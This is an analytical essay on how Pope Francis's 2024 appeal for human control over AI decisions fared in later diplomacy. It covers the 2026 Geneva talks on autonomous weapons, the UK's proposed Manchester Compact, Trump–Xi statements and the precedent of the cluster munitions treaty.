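The sentence on killing has been the most successful quotation from the address. Balestrero used it in Geneva, and Leo recalled it in his speech of 30 October 2026. Human Rights Watch sets it beside the statement in Leo's encyclical that nobody may leave the use of lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". The sentence is short, and a delegate can read it out without first defining an algorithm. Campaigners found it useful because they were already working with religious groups. Christian, Buddhist and Muslim organisations had joined an interfaith statement on autonomous weapons in 2023.

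Human control went further as a standard for states to meet, because lawyers know how to turn it into treaty duties. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold the laws of war, proposed that states limit what an autonomous weapon may attack, over how large an area and for how long, and that people be able to intervene and switch it off. An inspector could check most of these requirements. The phrase "meaningful human control" was not Francis's either. Article 36, a British campaign group, had brought it into the debate in 2013, so the other delegations already knew it when Holy See delegates used it.

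Meaningful human control is a weaker requirement than Francis's, which was that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon into a valley to destroy armoured vehicles has limited its targets, area and time, so some states would say that he has meaningful control. Francis's rule would still forbid the weapon. The closest a treaty could easily come to his rule is a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, which the Red Cross also proposed. Even that ban would not protect the vehicles' crews if the law counted the weapon as aimed at the vehicles.

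Nobody seems to have tried to put the demand that people make every decision into a treaty. It would apply to street lights as much as to parole. The European Union adopted a narrower version in 2016. Article 22 of its data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions such as when the person has consented. Because of the word "solely", the rule may not cover decisions where an official signs whatever the program recommends, which is the same problem as in the prison example.

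Francis also made his demand too late for it to be included in the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, had adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, four weeks before he spoke. The Holy See had taken part in the negotiations. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but not national defence, so it would have suited a rule about judges and prisoners. After its adoption, the weapons talks were the main place left for the Vatican's diplomats where states were still drafting anything.

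### What the Geneva meeting did

The parties to the weapons convention met in Geneva in November 2026 for their five-yearly review conference. Leo had urged them three weeks earlier to move towards a ban, but they did not agree to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented this. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal.

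The states at the conference told the expert group to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting "an international instrument", and postponed deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is finished. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross said it regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate.

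This was a defeat for the Holy See on the point it had pressed hardest. In five statements between the autumn of 2024 and October 2025, its delegates in New York had backed the UN Secretary-General's call for a binding ban by 2026. Governments will still be arguing over the legal form of the text in 2028. JURIST's account doesn't mention the Holy See, but it quotes the Red Cross asking again for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Francis had used the same phrase in Italian, though it had been part of the debate long before he used it.

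### Human control in London, Washington and Beijing

Nine days after the Geneva conference ended, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The title of his appeal, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), sounds like Francis, but Burnham had a different main worry, that a tipping point might be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. He wants a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, and Britain will pursue it while it chairs the G20 in 2027.

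Francis had touched on Burnham's worry only in a paragraph he didn't read aloud, about programs that improve by communicating with each other. His own demand for control was about what happens to the person affected by a program. A company could have perfect control over its AI system, in Burnham's sense, and still sell it to a town that closes the Harbour clinic because the system ranked it first for closure. The phrase "human oversight" can cover both ideas, and the Compact's negotiators would have to say whether it means oversight of the model or of how an office uses it.

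Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen that same month, and the two sides described the talks differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports the Chinese account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks.

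The Chinese wording matches Francis's demand for control, at least on its face. Bessent's wording is a weak form of Francis's demand that people decide. A soldier who presses a button to approve forty targets in a minute is "involved" in forty decisions, but Francis would not have said that those decisions were left to the soldier. Neither government offered a way for others to verify what it said.

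None of this shows that Francis influenced anyone. Burnham, Trump and Xi were not at Borgo Egnazia, since Britain and the United States had other leaders then and the guest lists didn't include China. Francis's influence also isn't needed to explain why Joe Biden agreed with Xi in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden had listened to Francis five months before, but his government had already committed itself in 2022 to keeping a human "in the loop" for those decisions.

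### Whether the appeals matter

One could argue from the record since 2023 that governments quote popes but ignore their requests. The Holy See asked for a moratorium on autonomous weapons in September 2023, August 2024 and February 2026, and no moratorium followed. Crux contrasted the last request with the policy of the United States, which was speeding up its military use of AI, including the development of autonomous weapons. The G7 leaders had thanked Francis but left his proposed ban out of their communiqué. The Catholic Herald reported that JD Vance, the American vice president, was among the politicians who engaged with Leo's encyclical. Six months later, his government opposed a treaty mandate in Geneva.

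An even plainer example came in September 2026. On the 14th, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two days later, Parolin told the Italian Parliament that "the future of humanity is really at stake" and asked for common rules made with everyone's involvement. The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns* reports both statements, along with Parolin's worry that some countries wanted to "go it alone". Trump later spoke more warmly of guardrails, but by then he was under pressure from many directions, and there is no sign that pressure from the Vatican was the reason.

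People who think papal appeals shape norms can reply that these appeals work slowly, and through law as well as persuasion. Treaties on the laws of war have long included the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. Under the clause, people in cases no treaty covers remain protected by the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Balestrero had this in mind when he told the Geneva group about an ever-growing *conscience publique* that "cannot be ignored". If a court or conference ever has to determine what the public conscience is on autonomous weapons, years of statements by popes, other religious leaders and campaigners will be part of the evidence. Lawyers disagree about how much effect the clause can have without a treaty to support it.

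They also have a good precedent. In November 2006, the parties to the same Geneva convention failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway then invited willing states to negotiate outside the convention. The Holy See joined Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru in the small core group that steered the process, and states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Four of those countries were among the seven that led the push for a binding protocol in Geneva in 2026.

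The Holy See's part in the cluster munitions treaty is better evidence that it can help create a norm than anything that has followed the G7 address. It had a seat in the drafting, willing partners and a weapon whose victims could be photographed. In 2024 Francis had about fifteen minutes at a summit whose communiqué was largely settled. The United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and in July 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated the same way would probably have the same weakness.
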